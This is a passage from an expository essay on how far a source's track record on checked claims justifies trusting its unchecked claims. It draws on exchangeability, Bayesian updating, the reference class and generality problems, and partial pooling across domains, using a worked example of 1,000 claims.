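# Inferring a source's accuracy on unchecked claims from its record on checked ones

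## What a track record shows and what it assumes

A track record is the part of a source's past output that other people have checked. People use the track records of doctors, weather services, newspapers, car mechanics and AI systems to decide how far to believe them about things nobody has checked. This inference rests on a premise, which philosophers who study trust in experts and statisticians who study prediction have both worked on identifying.

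Suppose a source makes 1,000 claims. Someone else checks 200 of them and finds that 184 are right and 16 are wrong, a success rate of 92%. Those 200 are the checked claims, meaning claims whose truth or falsity someone has established independently of the source. The other 800 are unchecked. Some of them may be checkable, meaning that someone could settle them now with the means available but hasn't. The rest are uncheckable, meaning that the people concerned can't settle them for now. Anyone who has to rely on this source will want to know how many of the 800 are right. The unchecked claims whose accuracy is in question are called the target claims, which here means all 800. The obvious answer is that 92% of them, or 736, are right.

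That answer may be correct, but the 200 results don't justify it without an assumption about how the 800 unchecked claims relate to the 200 checked ones.

### How a novice can test an expert

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can have good reason to trust one self-declared expert over a rival. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of bias or interest, and past track records. He thought track records might be the best of these, but they look impossible for a novice to use. Grading an expert's past answers requires knowing the right answers, and a novice by definition has no opinions in the field worth relying on.

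Goldman's solution is to distinguish esoteric from exoteric statements. An esoteric statement belongs to the expert's field, and a novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. An exoteric statement is one whose truth the novice can find out. The same statement can be esoteric to one person and exoteric to another, or change from one to the other over time. Goldman's example is a prediction that Santa Fe, New Mexico, will see a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether it was true, but anyone standing in a Santa Fe street on that day will know.

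A novice can note an astronomer's claim before being able to check it, and mark it right or wrong once checking becomes possible. If the same person keeps turning out right, the novice can infer that this person has some way of knowing that other people lack, without learning what it is. Sometimes the wait is short. An untrained person cannot say beforehand which treatment will fix a broken car or air conditioner, but can watch the repair and see the machine run again. Goldman also argues that lucky guessing is a poor explanation of repeated success, because many of these questions have a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient or which series of steps will land a spacecraft on the Moon.

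Goldman's "exoteric" and "esoteric" do not quite match "checkable" and "uncheckable". His terms are relative to a novice, whereas a claim counts as checked if anyone independent of the source has settled it, specialists included. Time can still make a claim checkable under either distinction, since nearly everybody can check an esoteric claim once it becomes exoteric.

In his chapter *Experts*, Thomas Grundmann accepts this reasoning, giving comets, two-day weather forecasts and the course of a pandemic as examples, but he sees "very tight limitations" on where it applies. By his account, history, politics, mathematics, philosophy and even biology are not predictive sciences in the required sense, and scientists confirm many predictions in laboratories, with results that laypeople cannot follow. Goldman himself concedes that jurors have no opportunity to look up expert witnesses' records.

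These complaints concern how seldom a novice gets a usable record, but there is another difficulty even when the record is long and excellent. Goldman writes that the novice can verify somebody's expertise "in a certain domain", and his definition of expertise includes the capacity to reach true answers to new questions in that domain. So a record that proves expertise supports the source's unchecked claims in the same domain, but it does not settle where that domain ends. Fifty correct eclipse predictions are good grounds for believing the fifty-first. Whether they are also grounds for believing the same astronomer about the origin of the Moon depends on whether the domain is eclipses, the motions of the solar system, or astronomy, and all three descriptions fit the fifty successes equally well.

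A good record on one kind of claim may be poor evidence about another, even when the same person makes both claims about the same car. Neil Levy, in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), points out that new brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can replace brake pads, but not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing. A mechanic who is skilled at the work could still be dishonest or mistaken about whether it was needed. The customer can check the first claim by braking but has no comparable way to check the second. One might ask friends how often their mechanics recommend new pads, but the differences could come from how and where the friends drive. Levy notes that a proper comparison would need a large sample of drivers assigned to mechanics at random.

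Levy concludes, much more pessimistically, that novices can only use tests like Goldman's to extend trust they already have to new people and claims. One need not go that far. Goldman does show that a record can reveal an ability, but does not state the condition under which success on claims in the record carries over to claims outside it. Probability theory provides such a condition.

### Exchangeability

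The condition is exchangeability. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in *La prévision* (1937), used it to answer the old philosophical problem of induction, which is how observations of the past can justify expectations about the future. A set of claims is exchangeable for a given person when that person's probabilities for which ones are right stay the same if the claims are reordered or swapped. In symbols, let Xᵢ be 1 if claim i is right and 0 if it is wrong. Then X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable if

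P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_σ(1), …, Xₙ = x_σ(n))

for every string of zeros and ones x₁, …, xₙ and every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n. With three claims, this means that "right, right, wrong", "right, wrong, right" and "wrong, right, right" all get the same probability. How many claims are right matters, and which ones does not.

Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and it allows results on checked claims to change the probability that an unchecked one is right. Suppose someone thinks a source is equally likely to be 95% accurate or 60% accurate. The probability that the first claim is right is then 77.5%. If it is right, the probability for the second rises to about 81%, because a success is some evidence that the source is the more accurate kind. The claims are exchangeable, since their order makes no difference, but they are not independent. If the person treated them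 as independent, 200 results would not change the probability for claim 201.

Exchangeability also expresses the information a person has about the claims, not a fact about the claims themselves. Fortini and Petrone (2024) stress this feature of de Finetti's work in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*. Their example is an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportion. The proportion is already fixed, and no random process chose it. A person who sees no information in the order of the draws will still reason as if chance had picked the proportion first and then the balls.

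Jonathan Rougier, in *Exchangeability, the 'Histogram Theorem', and population inference* (2015), says that treating one's beliefs about a population as exchangeable means choosing to ignore everything about it except the values in the sample. For the source's 1,000 claims, that means ignoring each claim's subject, its date, how hard it was to get right, and whether somebody decided to check it. Rougier thinks this choice is often expedient and sometimes fair.

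### De Finetti's theorem

De Finetti proved that this modest-looking condition has a strong consequence. Take an endless sequence of right/wrong claims that a person judges exchangeable. That person must then be certain that the proportion of right claims settles down to some limit θ as the sequence goes on, and the probability of any particular run of n results with s right must have the form

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dπ(θ)

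where π is a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. The expression θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ is the probability of those results if every claim were an independent draw with the same chance θ of being right. The integral averages it over the person's uncertainty about θ.

Anyone who judges the claims exchangeable has to reason as though the source had a fixed but unknown accuracy that is the same for every claim. Bruce Hill, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference* (1989), explains why this mattered to statisticians. In his view, assuming a model such as "each claim is right with probability θ" was an act of faith before de Finetti. Afterwards, the model followed from a judgement about observable things, which a person can inspect and dispute.

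The source made 1,000 claims, not infinitely many, and Hill argues that statisticians should work with the finite version and keep the infinite one for approximation and insight. Exchangeable claims in a finite set behave exactly like balls drawn without replacement from an urn, where an unknown number K of the 1,000 balls are marked "right" and the person has some distribution over K. Treating the claims as independent draws with one unknown accuracy is then only an approximation. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) gives a bound on its error. For right/wrong claims, the distance between the true distribution of the first k results out of n and the nearest mixture of independent draws is at most 4k/n. The bound is 0.04 for 10 claims out of 1,000, which is reassuring, but 0.8 for 200 out of 1,000, which is too loose to rely on. The calculation below does not depend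 on the approximation, because the urn gives the same answer.

### Updating on 184 out of 200

If a person considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely before any checking (a uniform prior), Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at each accuracy θ by θ¹⁸⁴(1 − θ)¹⁶, the probability of those particular 184 correct and 16 incorrect results if the accuracy were θ. Rescaling the product so that the total probability is 1 gives a Beta distribution with parameters 185 and 17. Its mean is 185/202, or 91.6%, and 95% of its probability lies between about 87% and 95%.

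The mean is also the probability that the next claim is right, if that claim is exchangeable with the rest. In general, this probability is (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is the proportion right after adding one imaginary right claim and one imaginary wrong claim to the record. If all 1,000 claims are exchangeable, about 733 of the other 800 are expected to be right, with a 95% range of roughly 695 to 763. The urn gives the same figures if every value of K from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely before any claims are checked.

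The uniform prior has little effect on the result. Someone who begins more sceptically, as if five right and five wrong claims had already been checked, ends at 189/210, or 90%. Rougier's Histogram Theorem leads to a similar conclusion without requiring a full prior. The next claim will bring the record to either 185 or 184 right out of 201, and the theorem requires only a judgement of how probable these two totals seemed, relative to each other, before any checking. If neither seemed more than 20% more probable than the other, the probability that the next claim is wrong lies between about 7% and 10%, whatever else the person believed. The add-one rule gives 8.4%. Hill quotes de Finetti as saying that, under exchangeability, the subjective factors "never have too pronounced an influence, provided that the experience be rich enough".

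People with different starting opinions therefore reach similar estimates after 200 results, but only if they have already judged the same claims exchangeable. The 91.6% estimate depends on that judgment as well as on the data.

### From the 200 to the 800

Suppose Ann and Ben both know that a source has made 1,000 claims, of which 200 have been checked and 184 of those were correct. Ann judges all 1,000 claims exchangeable. Ben judges the claims exchangeable within the checked group and within the unchecked group, but he thinks the source's accuracy may differ greatly between the groups and sees no connection between the two. Both start with uniform priors, and both end up estimating the source's accuracy on the kind of claim that gets checked at about 91.6%. For an unchecked claim, Ann's estimate is also 91.6%, while Ben's is still 50%.

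The 200 results cannot show which of them is being sensible, because before the checking began Ann and Ben gave the same probability to every possible pattern of results. No pattern could therefore be evidence for one view against the other. The same would be true of 20,000 checked claims. A longer record narrows the range for the accuracy on checked claims but does not help settle the dispute about the unchecked ones. A strange pattern, such as a long run of successes followed by a run of failures, could give both of them reason to doubt that the checked claims are exchangeable among themselves, but neither would learn from it how the unchecked claims compare.

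Few people would agree with Ben that a source's success on one set of claims is no guide at all to another. A more moderate view is that the claims are partially exchangeable, meaning exchangeable within groups such as subject domains but not across them, and that the groups may resemble one another to some degree. How closely they resemble one another is again a judgement. Ben's doubt is not unreasonable, though. In Levy's example, a customer who has verified a hundred of a mechanic's repairs has learned little about whether they were necessary.

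Lindley and Novick (1979), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, centre their account of statistics on the inference from a set of observed units to a further unit. They argue that standard procedures concentrate on the observed units and tend to neglect their connection to the further one. They show why the connection matters with an example in which forty patients receive a treatment and forty do not. Half of the treated patients recover, against 40% of the untreated, yet among men and women separately the recovery rate is ten points higher without treatment. This is Simpson's paradox, and it arises here because most of the treated patients were men, who recover more often whether or not they are treated. Lindley and Novick conclude that no treatment is the better choice for a new patient of unknown sex.

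They then keep the same numbers but change what the numbers describe. Treated and untreated patients become white and black varieties of a plant, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become plants that grew tall and plants that stayed short. The white variety, which replaces the treatment, now seems the better one to plant. The same counts support opposite advice because a new patient should be grouped with patients of the same sex, while a new plant should be grouped with the whole crop. The table alone can't show which grouping is right.

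Writing about a related judgement, that measurement errors are symmetric, Hill sees no hope of showing it correct or incorrect except by seeing how well it predicts. That is a good test for claims that someone will eventually check, but nobody has yet been able to run it on the 800 unchecked claims.

### Random choice, and the lack of it

A source's record on checked claims is good evidence of its accuracy on unchecked ones if the checked claims were chosen at random. Suppose a checker numbers a source's claims from 1 to 1,000 and draws 200 numbers by lot. Some claims may be trivially easy to get right and others nearly hopeless, but each has the same one-in-five chance of being checked, so the checked and unchecked claims differ only by luck. The likely effect of luck can be calculated. If 920 of the 1,000 claims were right, about 95% of such draws would give a success rate within 3.4 percentage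 points of the true 92%.

This is why Fortini and Petrone treat exchangeability as the natural judgement in random sampling, and why Rougier begins by assuming that the sampling is "ignorable", which roughly means that the model can safely leave out how units came into the sample. A lottery guarantees ignorability, but without one somebody has to argue that it holds.

In the example there was no lottery. Suppose each claim carries a label. Routine claims concern matters that come up constantly in the source's line of work, and specialist claims concern matters that few people know well. The 1,000 claims divide like this:

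| | Routine | Specialist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Unchecked | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| All claims | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

If the checked claims had been chosen at random, about 80 of them would be routine, give or take a dozen. Instead, 160 are routine, about thirteen standard deviations more than expected. Whoever did the checking either strongly preferred routine claims or found them much easier to settle.

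Ann's original judgement ignored this information. Swapping a checked claim for an unchecked one now usually means swapping a routine claim for a specialist one. If she believes the source does equally well on both kinds, she can make the swap without changing any probability, and the labels give her no reason to revise the 92%. If she suspects that specialist claims are harder to get right, the 1,000 claims are no longer exchangeable for her. The 92% then describes claims that are four-fifths routine, while the unchecked claims she wants to know about are seven-tenths specialist. For every ten percentage points by which the source is more accurate on routine claims than on specialist ones, its accuracy is five points lower on the 800 unchecked claims than on the 200 checked ones. The range of 87% to 95% does not account for this difference, because it allows only for chance variation in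 200 results from a single unknown accuracy.

Even the five-point rule assumes that the checked claims of each kind are typical of that kind. The 40 specialist claims that somebody managed to settle may well have been among the easiest of the 600.

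## Choosing which of a source's claims to count together

A source's claims can be divided by subject, such as medical or legal, or by date, such as this month or last year, as well as into routine and specialist. Each group has its own success rate. Suppose the 200 checked claims in the example break down as follows, where each cell shows the number right out of the number checked.

| | Routine | Specialist | Total |
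|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 28 of 30 | 15 of 20 | 43 of 50 |
| Other | 124 of 130 | 17 of 20 | 141 of 150 |
| Total | 152 of 160 | 32 of 40 | 184 of 200 |

One of the 800 unchecked claims, made this month, is that two drugs are dangerous in combination. It is both a medical claim and a specialist one. The source was right on 92% of all its checked claims, 86% of the medical ones, 80% of the specialist ones and 75% of those that were both. Checkers have settled only three specialist medical claims from this month, and the source got all three right, which makes 100%. All these figures are calculated correctly, but the counts don't show which of them, if any, is the probability that the drug claim is right.

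### The reference class problem

A reference class is the group of claims whose success rate someone takes as the probability that a given claim is right. Every claim belongs to many groups, so someone has to choose one. Philosophers have worried about how to choose since John Venn wrote about the problem in 1866. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it arises on every common interpretation of probability, not only the one that treats probabilities as frequencies.

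The choice of which cases to count together mattered in an American drug sentencing. In 1991 officers at New York's JFK airport caught Charles Shonubi carrying 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total for all eight. The trial court first multiplied 427.7 by eight, but that judgment was overturned for lack of "specific evidence". The prosecution then added evidence of the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers at JFK during the same period. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, points out that it is unclear why that group was the right one, rather than all smugglers at JFK or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi also collected tolls on the George Washington Bridge, so he belonged to the class of toll collectors as well.

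Hans Reichenbach gave the best-known answer in 1949: use the narrowest class for which one can compile reliable statistics. For the drug claim, this probably rules out the three claims from this month and favours the 20 specialist medical ones, although Reichenbach did not say how many cases are enough. A deeper problem is that classes cannot always be ranked by narrowness. Medical claims and specialist claims overlap, for example, but neither group contains the other. If the checkers had kept only the table's row and column totals, Reichenbach would have advised collecting data on the overlap.

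Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, thinks we can do better than that. When a case falls into two overlapping classes with success rates r₁ and r₂, and nobody has a figure for the overlap, Thorn puts the probability at

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

Thorn's example is a man who lives in a south-facing flat, where 60% of residents own cars, and on the third floor, where 40% do. The formula gives a 50% chance that he owns one, which seems fair. For the drug claim, with rates of 86% and 80%, it gives 96%. This is strange, because the source does worse on both medical and specialist claims than its average of 92%. The formula treats 50% as the neutral rate, so it counts any rate above 50% as evidence that the claim is true, which makes it a poor guide to a source that is usually right.

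### The generality problem

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, encountered the same difficulty with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs. On this view, good eyesight justifies beliefs and guessing does not, because eyesight is usually accurate.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, objected that reliabilism is incomplete. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple tree, and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. This chain of events happens only once, so it has no success rate. Only a type of process has one, and the chain belongs to endlessly many types. It is a case of forming a belief by sight, of judging a species from the shape of a leaf, and of classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction (the window).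 The second type may be very reliable, while the third is generally unreliable. Until reliabilists say which type counts, they argue, the theory implies nothing about whether Smith's belief is justified.

They set three conditions on a solution. It must follow a general principle and not pick types case by case. The types must have success rates that fit sensible judgements about which beliefs are justified. The solution must also stay true to reliabilism, so it can't simply sort beliefs by whether they have good evidence. Everyday categories fail because too many of them fit Smith's belief, and because they are often too broad. A hasty glance, for example, is enough to tell that there is a tree in the garden but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories fail too, because the same process falls under many of them, such as electrochemical, organic, perceptual and visual.

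Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that the generality problem affects every plausible theory of justification, not only reliabilism. Any such theory has to allow that people can sometimes justify a belief by knowing that they reached it in a highly reliable way. For example, a doctor might believe that a patient is in danger because a statistical model with an excellent record estimates a high risk. But the patient is also elderly and at a particular hospital, and the model may be more or less accurate for each of those groups. So the doctor has to explain why the model's overall record is the one that matters, whatever her theory of justification. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes Bishop's argument. Their disagreement makes little difference to anyone who relies on a track record, because trusting a claim on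 the grounds that its source is usually right is the kind of justification Bishop describes.

### Dividing a class until nothing makes a difference

James Beebe proposed a statistical answer in 2004, and Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, worked out what it implies. Beebe first requires that the processes in a class solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities. Among the classes that pass, the relevant one is the broadest that no statistically relevant factor divides. A factor F is statistically relevant to a class T if

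P(true | T and F) ≠ P(true | T).

The rule seems attractive at first when applied to the drug claim. It excludes the class of all claims, because the source does worse on specialist claims than on claims in general. It also excludes the class of specialist claims, because the source does worse on the medical ones. If dividing the medical claims further (by day of the week, for example) makes no difference to the source's accuracy, the rule selects the class of medical claims.

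Dutant and Olsson prove that this division continues until each class contains only right claims or only wrong ones. Suppose the drug claim is right and Beebe's class for it contains some wrong claims. The right claims in that class form a subclass with a success rate of 100%, which differs from the rate for the whole class. Being right is therefore a statistically relevant factor, and the class can be divided further. The class for a right claim must then have a success rate of 100%, and by the same reasoning the class for a wrong claim must have a success rate of zero. Since the rule takes these rates as the source's reliability, nobody can apply it without already knowing whether the claim is right.

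The collapse can also happen when the classes are defined without mentioning truth. Suppose someone multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them. For the numbers from 1 to 10, this method gets one of the 100 products right, because 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 are both 4. For the numbers from 1 to 3, it gets one of nine right, and for 2 and 3 alone, one of four. Each narrowing changes the success rate, so under Beebe's rule the class shrinks until its only member is 2 × 2, where the rate is 100%. That rate doesn't show that the person is a reliable judge of what 2 × 2 is.

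Dutant and Olsson show that dividing a class only when a factor changes the rate by some minimum amount, so as to ignore small differences, fails for any minimum below 50 percentage points. The rule would still divide every class that contains both right and wrong claims into those two groups. If half or fewer of the claims are right, the class's rate is at least 50 points below the 100% rate of its right claims, and otherwise it is more than 50 points above the 0% rate of its wrong ones.

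A better repair comes from Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability gave Beebe the idea. Salmon allowed only factors that we can identify without reference to the outcome. If the question is how often draws from an urn come up red, "every third draw" is admissible and "every draw of a red ball" is not. This blocks the proof, but Dutant and Olsson raise another objection. Suppose Smith is bad at identifying trees and calls anything with biggish leaves a maple. Among maples, Smith will usually be right. We can identify whether Smith is near maples without asking whether his belief is true, so the repaired rule may count the belief as reliably formed, although Smith has no idea what a maple looks like.

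For a theory of justified belief, that is a serious objection. But someone judging a source wants to know how probable it is that a given claim is right, and anyone who knows that Smith is standing among maples should use that knowledge. Dutant and Olsson accept that Salmon's idea makes sense for the probabilities of single events. They also show that a claim can belong to two different broadest undivided classes, so the rule doesn't always pick out one. This too matters little to someone who only wants a probability. The overlap of the two classes is a subclass of both, so if neither class divides, both must have the same success rate as the overlap.

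What remains is a shortage of data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, note that no finite record can show that a class is undivided, since there are always more ways to divide it. With 20 checked claims, almost any factor will seem to make a difference. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, suggests treating the choice as one of statistical model selection. One standard tool, the Akaike Information Criterion, scores each way of grouping the data by how well it fits, with a penalty for every extra rate that it has to estimate. Lower scores are better. For the 200 checked claims the scores are:

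| Grouping | Rates to estimate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for everything | 1 | 113.5 |
| Medical and other | 2 | 112.6 |
| Routine and specialist | 2 | 107.6 |
| All four cells | 4 | 110.7 |

The criterion favors splitting the claims into routine and specialist. The source seems less accurate on medical claims, but the difference is too small to justify estimating two more rates from so few checked claims. This method gives the drug claim an estimated accuracy of 80%. The method is a sensible use of a small record, but the criterion estimates how well a grouping will predict new cases from the same population as the checked ones, and the 800 unchecked claims may not come from that population.

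### How people ordinarily sort

Olsson (2016), in *A Naturalistic Approach to the Generality Problem*, thinks that reliabilists don't need an explicit rule for sorting belief-forming processes if people already sort them in much the same way. Olsson proposes an experiment in which two groups watch the same twenty or so film clips of somebody coming to believe something. One group says whether each belief is justified, and the other says whether the person acquired it in a reliable way. Matching answers would support reliabilism as an account of the everyday idea of justification. Olsson reads Conee and Feldman as predicting that the first group will agree among themselves while the second group's answers will vary widely.

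Martin Jönsson, who suggested the film clips, has tested how people describe such episodes and found wide agreement. People say that someone saw, heard or speculated, and seldom add conditions. This may well rescue reliabilism as an account of what ordinary people mean by "justified", but it helps much less with the drug claim. If asked why somebody believes that claim, most people would probably answer that the source said so. That answer groups the claim with everything else the source says, which gives an estimate of 92%. Agreement about how to describe the belief can't show that the source is as accurate on specialist medicine as on everything else.

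### Counting only cases like the one at hand

Conee and Feldman use William Alston's definition of a reliable process as one that would yield a high proportion of truths over a wide range of the situations people typically encounter. A very wide range is a problem when judging AI systems. A program that labels everyday photographs well may fail on the same objects seen from unusual angles, and it will produce nonsense for most possible patterns of pixels. It is unreliable over all possible inputs, but it would be odd to conclude that nobody may ever believe its label for an ordinary photograph.

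Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, describe Buijsman's account, on which a belief can come from a reliable process even if the process is reliable only in a local range of circumstances. The range covers inputs similar to the actual one and must be large enough that success within it is not an accident. For example, adding the two numbers gives the right answer to 2 × 2, but the account does not count it as a reliable way to multiply because it gives wrong answers to similar problems such as 2 × 3 and 3 × 3.

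For this to work, the judge must decide which claims count as similar without looking at where the source succeeds. Otherwise the range will shrink around the successes and Beebe's collapse will return. It also makes sense to group claims by what they assert. If the source says that two drugs interact, the relevant cases are those where it asserted an interaction and those where it failed to report one that existed. A source that reported an interaction for every pair of drugs would never miss one, so only its false alarms would show that its warnings are uninformative.

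The local approach is right to use the source's accuracy on claims similar to the drug claim. But someone still has to decide how similar the claims must be, and a stricter standard leaves fewer checked claims. The record has 20 checked specialist medical claims, but may have only two about drug interactions. A similarity measure also uses only recorded features, so it may rate two claims as similar even though one was easy to settle and everyone who tried to settle the other has failed.

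### Making many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert separate the problem of assigning a probability to one case from the problem of doing so for thousands. They illustrate the single case with a puzzle about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Ten of those attending were Boy Scouts, of whom nine paid, and three were Canadians, of whom two paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The probability that he failed to pay is 99% if we class him with the crowd, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians. (The exact counts happen to settle the matter: nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so somebody is both, and that can only be Alfred. Without the total, nothing would settle it.)

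Roth and Tolbert argue that such arbitrary choices do not accumulate when a statistical model makes thousands of predictions, because we can use frequent disagreements between two models to find out that at least one of them is wrong.

The example source can be modeled by subject or by difficulty. The subject model gives every medical claim an 86% chance of being right and every other claim 94%. The difficulty model gives routine claims 95% and specialist claims 80%. Each matches the record on the classes used to build it. On the 40 specialist claims, however, the subject model predicts an average of 90%, while the source got 32 right, or 80%, which matches the difficulty model. Lowering the subject model's predictions by ten points there gives 76% for specialist medical claims and 84% for other specialist claims. On the 30 routine medical claims, the subject model predicts 86% and the difficulty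 model 95%, while the source got 93% right. Raising the subject model's prediction to 93% there leaves the two models within four points of each other on every type of claim.

The general argument works the same way. Suppose two models differ by more than some amount ε on at least a fraction ε of all cases. Split those cases into two groups according to which model gives the higher figure. At least one group contains ε/2 or more of all cases. Within that group the models' average predictions are more than ε apart, so the true rate can't lie within ε/2 of both. Correcting whichever model is further off in that group reduces its squared error, the average squared gap between its predictions and what happened, by an amount on the order of ε³. Squared error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end after on the order of 1/ε³ rounds. The two models then differ by more than ε on less than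 a fraction ε of cases, and both are at least as accurate as they were at the start.

According to Roth and Tolbert, models that are already fairly good can be brought to agree to within five points on 95% of cases, with 95% confidence, using at most about 34,000 labelled cases (cases whose right answer is known). This number does not grow with the amount of information recorded about each case. The result is strong for an insurer or a hospital, which eventually learns what happened to nearly everyone. As Roth and Tolbert acknowledge, it does not settle Alfred's probability.

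The argument is much weaker for the 800 unchecked claims. The theorem requires labelled cases drawn from the same distribution as the cases to predict, and unchecked claims have no labels. If the two models disagreed about a kind of claim that nobody ever checks, there would be no labels to correct them with. Near-agreement on the checked claims may not carry over either, because only 20% of those are specialist, against 70% of the unchecked ones. If two models disagreed on only 5% of the checked claims, all of them specialist, that would be a quarter of the checked specialist claims. If they disagreed on a quarter of the unchecked specialist claims too, that would be 17.5% of all the unchecked claims. Two models fitted to the same 200 claims could also agree on the other 800 because they make the same mistake.

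### Deep networks

Buchholz makes a bolder claim for deep neural networks, models that pass data through many layers of adjustable weights. A good reference class should be narrow, contain enough data to be reliable, and be homogeneous, meaning that it takes account of every relevant feature and no irrelevant ones. In classical statistics these aims conflict. A model with very many features and few cases tends to overfit, memorising chance patterns in the data and then predicting badly.

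Some deep networks seem to avoid this. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises as it starts to memorise its training data. Once the model is large enough to fit that data perfectly, further growth can make the error fall again, often below its earlier low. Researchers think one reason is the training method, which tends to find simple solutions that give irrelevant features little or no weight. Buchholz concludes that in data with very many features per case, such a network can in effect find a narrow, homogeneous reference class that still predicts well.

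Roth and Tolbert reject this, arguing that equally accurate networks often give different predictions for the same individual. This seems to me a sound objection to the idea that a network finds *the* class for a case, but it does not refute the narrower point that networks can predict well from very detailed descriptions. Buchholz's argument also has limits. It concerns prediction, not explanation, and it depends on training succeeding and on small changes to the input not causing errors. Above all, it depends on the training cases and the new ones coming independently from one distribution. Grote and colleagues stress that the standard guarantees no longer hold when the distribution changes.

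An AI developer with a hundred thousand checked answers could train a network to estimate the chance that each new answer is right. This would be much better than using one overall success rate, but the network would still learn only from answers that somebody managed to check.

### Settling the class before looking at the results

No rule can identify the right class from the counts alone, but someone judging the source can at least avoid choosing a class because its counts are convenient. Cheng worries that without a principle for preferring one class to another, people can manipulate statistics in court. An admirer of the source could truthfully report a perfect record on specialist medical claims this month, while a critic could truthfully report 75% by counting a different class of claims.

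The remedy is to choose before seeing which claims were right. The judge starts by listing the features that ought to matter and the reasons for expecting it. Subject and difficulty are obvious candidates. So is the date, if the source has changed its methods or an AI system has had an update. Every feature on the list must be one that we can also record for unchecked claims, because otherwise we could not place the drug claim in any of the classes. (Deciding which descriptions are fit to carry over to new cases at all is a further problem, which Nelson Goodman made famous.)

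Next, the judge picks a main class by looking at how many checked claims each class contains, without looking at how many were right. For the drug claim, the class of 40 specialist claims might seem a reasonable compromise between closeness and size. The judge works out the success rate only after making this choice, because, as Grote and colleagues explain, using the same data to choose a model and to score it tends to bias the estimate in the model's favor. The scores in the model-selection table do use the results, so a judge who chooses a class by those scores should first set some checked claims aside, then use them only once, after the choice is final, to estimate the success rate.

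Finally, the judge reports the estimate for the main class along with those for broader and narrower ones. Statisticians can also pool the records of several classes to avoid relying on one, but the separate estimates are still worth seeing. These are the figures for the drug claim, with 95% ranges calculated from a uniform prior.

| Class | Checked | Right | Success rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
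| All claims | 200 | 184 | 92% | 87–95% |
| Medical | 50 | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Specialist (main class) | 40 | 32 | 80% | 65–89% |
| Specialist medical | 20 | 15 | 75% | 53–89% |
| Specialist medical, this month | 3 | 3 | 100% | 40–99% |

The choice of class matters here because the estimate falls by 17 points as the class narrows toward the drug claim. It rises in the last row, but three successes are too few to show that the source has improved. The ranges overlap a good deal, so part of the fall may be luck. But reporting only the 92% would hide the fall.

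## Combining a source's records from several domains

The last table gives 75% for the drug claim if only the 20 specialist medical claims count, and 80% if all 40 specialist claims do. Neither figure uses the 160 routine claims. Instead of choosing one class, a judge can use partial pooling, which estimates each domain's accuracy partly from its own record and partly from the other domains' records. Partial pooling does not require all the claims to be exchangeable, but it does require a judgement about the domains.

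### Exchangeable within a domain

In a 1938 passage quoted in *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021), de Finetti described full exchangeability as the limiting case in which the "analogy" between events becomes absolute. More often, people see some likeness between two kinds of event without thinking them interchangeable, which de Finetti called partial exchangeability. Someone who judges claims partially exchangeable by subject can swap two medical claims without changing any probability, but swapping a medical claim with a legal one may change some. According to *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016), de Finetti did not think rationality required any of these symmetries, so people are free to separate claims into groups wherever they see a difference.

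Diaconis (2022), in *Partial Exchangeability for Contingency Tables*, gives de Finetti's theorem for two groups. Suppose a person judges the claims in each group exchangeable whatever the results in the other group, and both groups could go on without end. The probability of any particular set of results, with s right out of n in one group and t right out of m in the other, must then have the form

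∫∫ pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ qᵗ(1 − q)ᵐ⁻ᵗ dμ(p, q)

where p and q are the unknown accuracies of the two groups and μ is the person's probability distribution over pairs of accuracies. Full exchangeability leaves a person uncertain about one accuracy. Here there are two, and the person also needs an opinion about how they go together.

Ann and Ben held opposite opinions about this. Let p be the source's accuracy on checked claims and q its accuracy on unchecked ones, and picture every pair (p, q) as a point in a square. Ann puts all her probability on the diagonal, where p equals q, while Ben spreads his evenly over the whole square. De Finetti suggested priors between these extremes, with a density proportional to

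e^(−A(p − q)²)

where a large A suits someone who thinks the two groups are nearly alike. With A = 0 this is Ben's prior, and as A grows it approaches Ann's. After 184 right out of 200, the estimate for an unchecked claim is 50% with A = 0, about 72% with A = 5, about 88% with A = 50 and 91.6% in the limit. The 200 results give practically no help in choosing A, because they all come from one group. Learning how much groups differ takes results from several groups.

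### Domains with a common distribution

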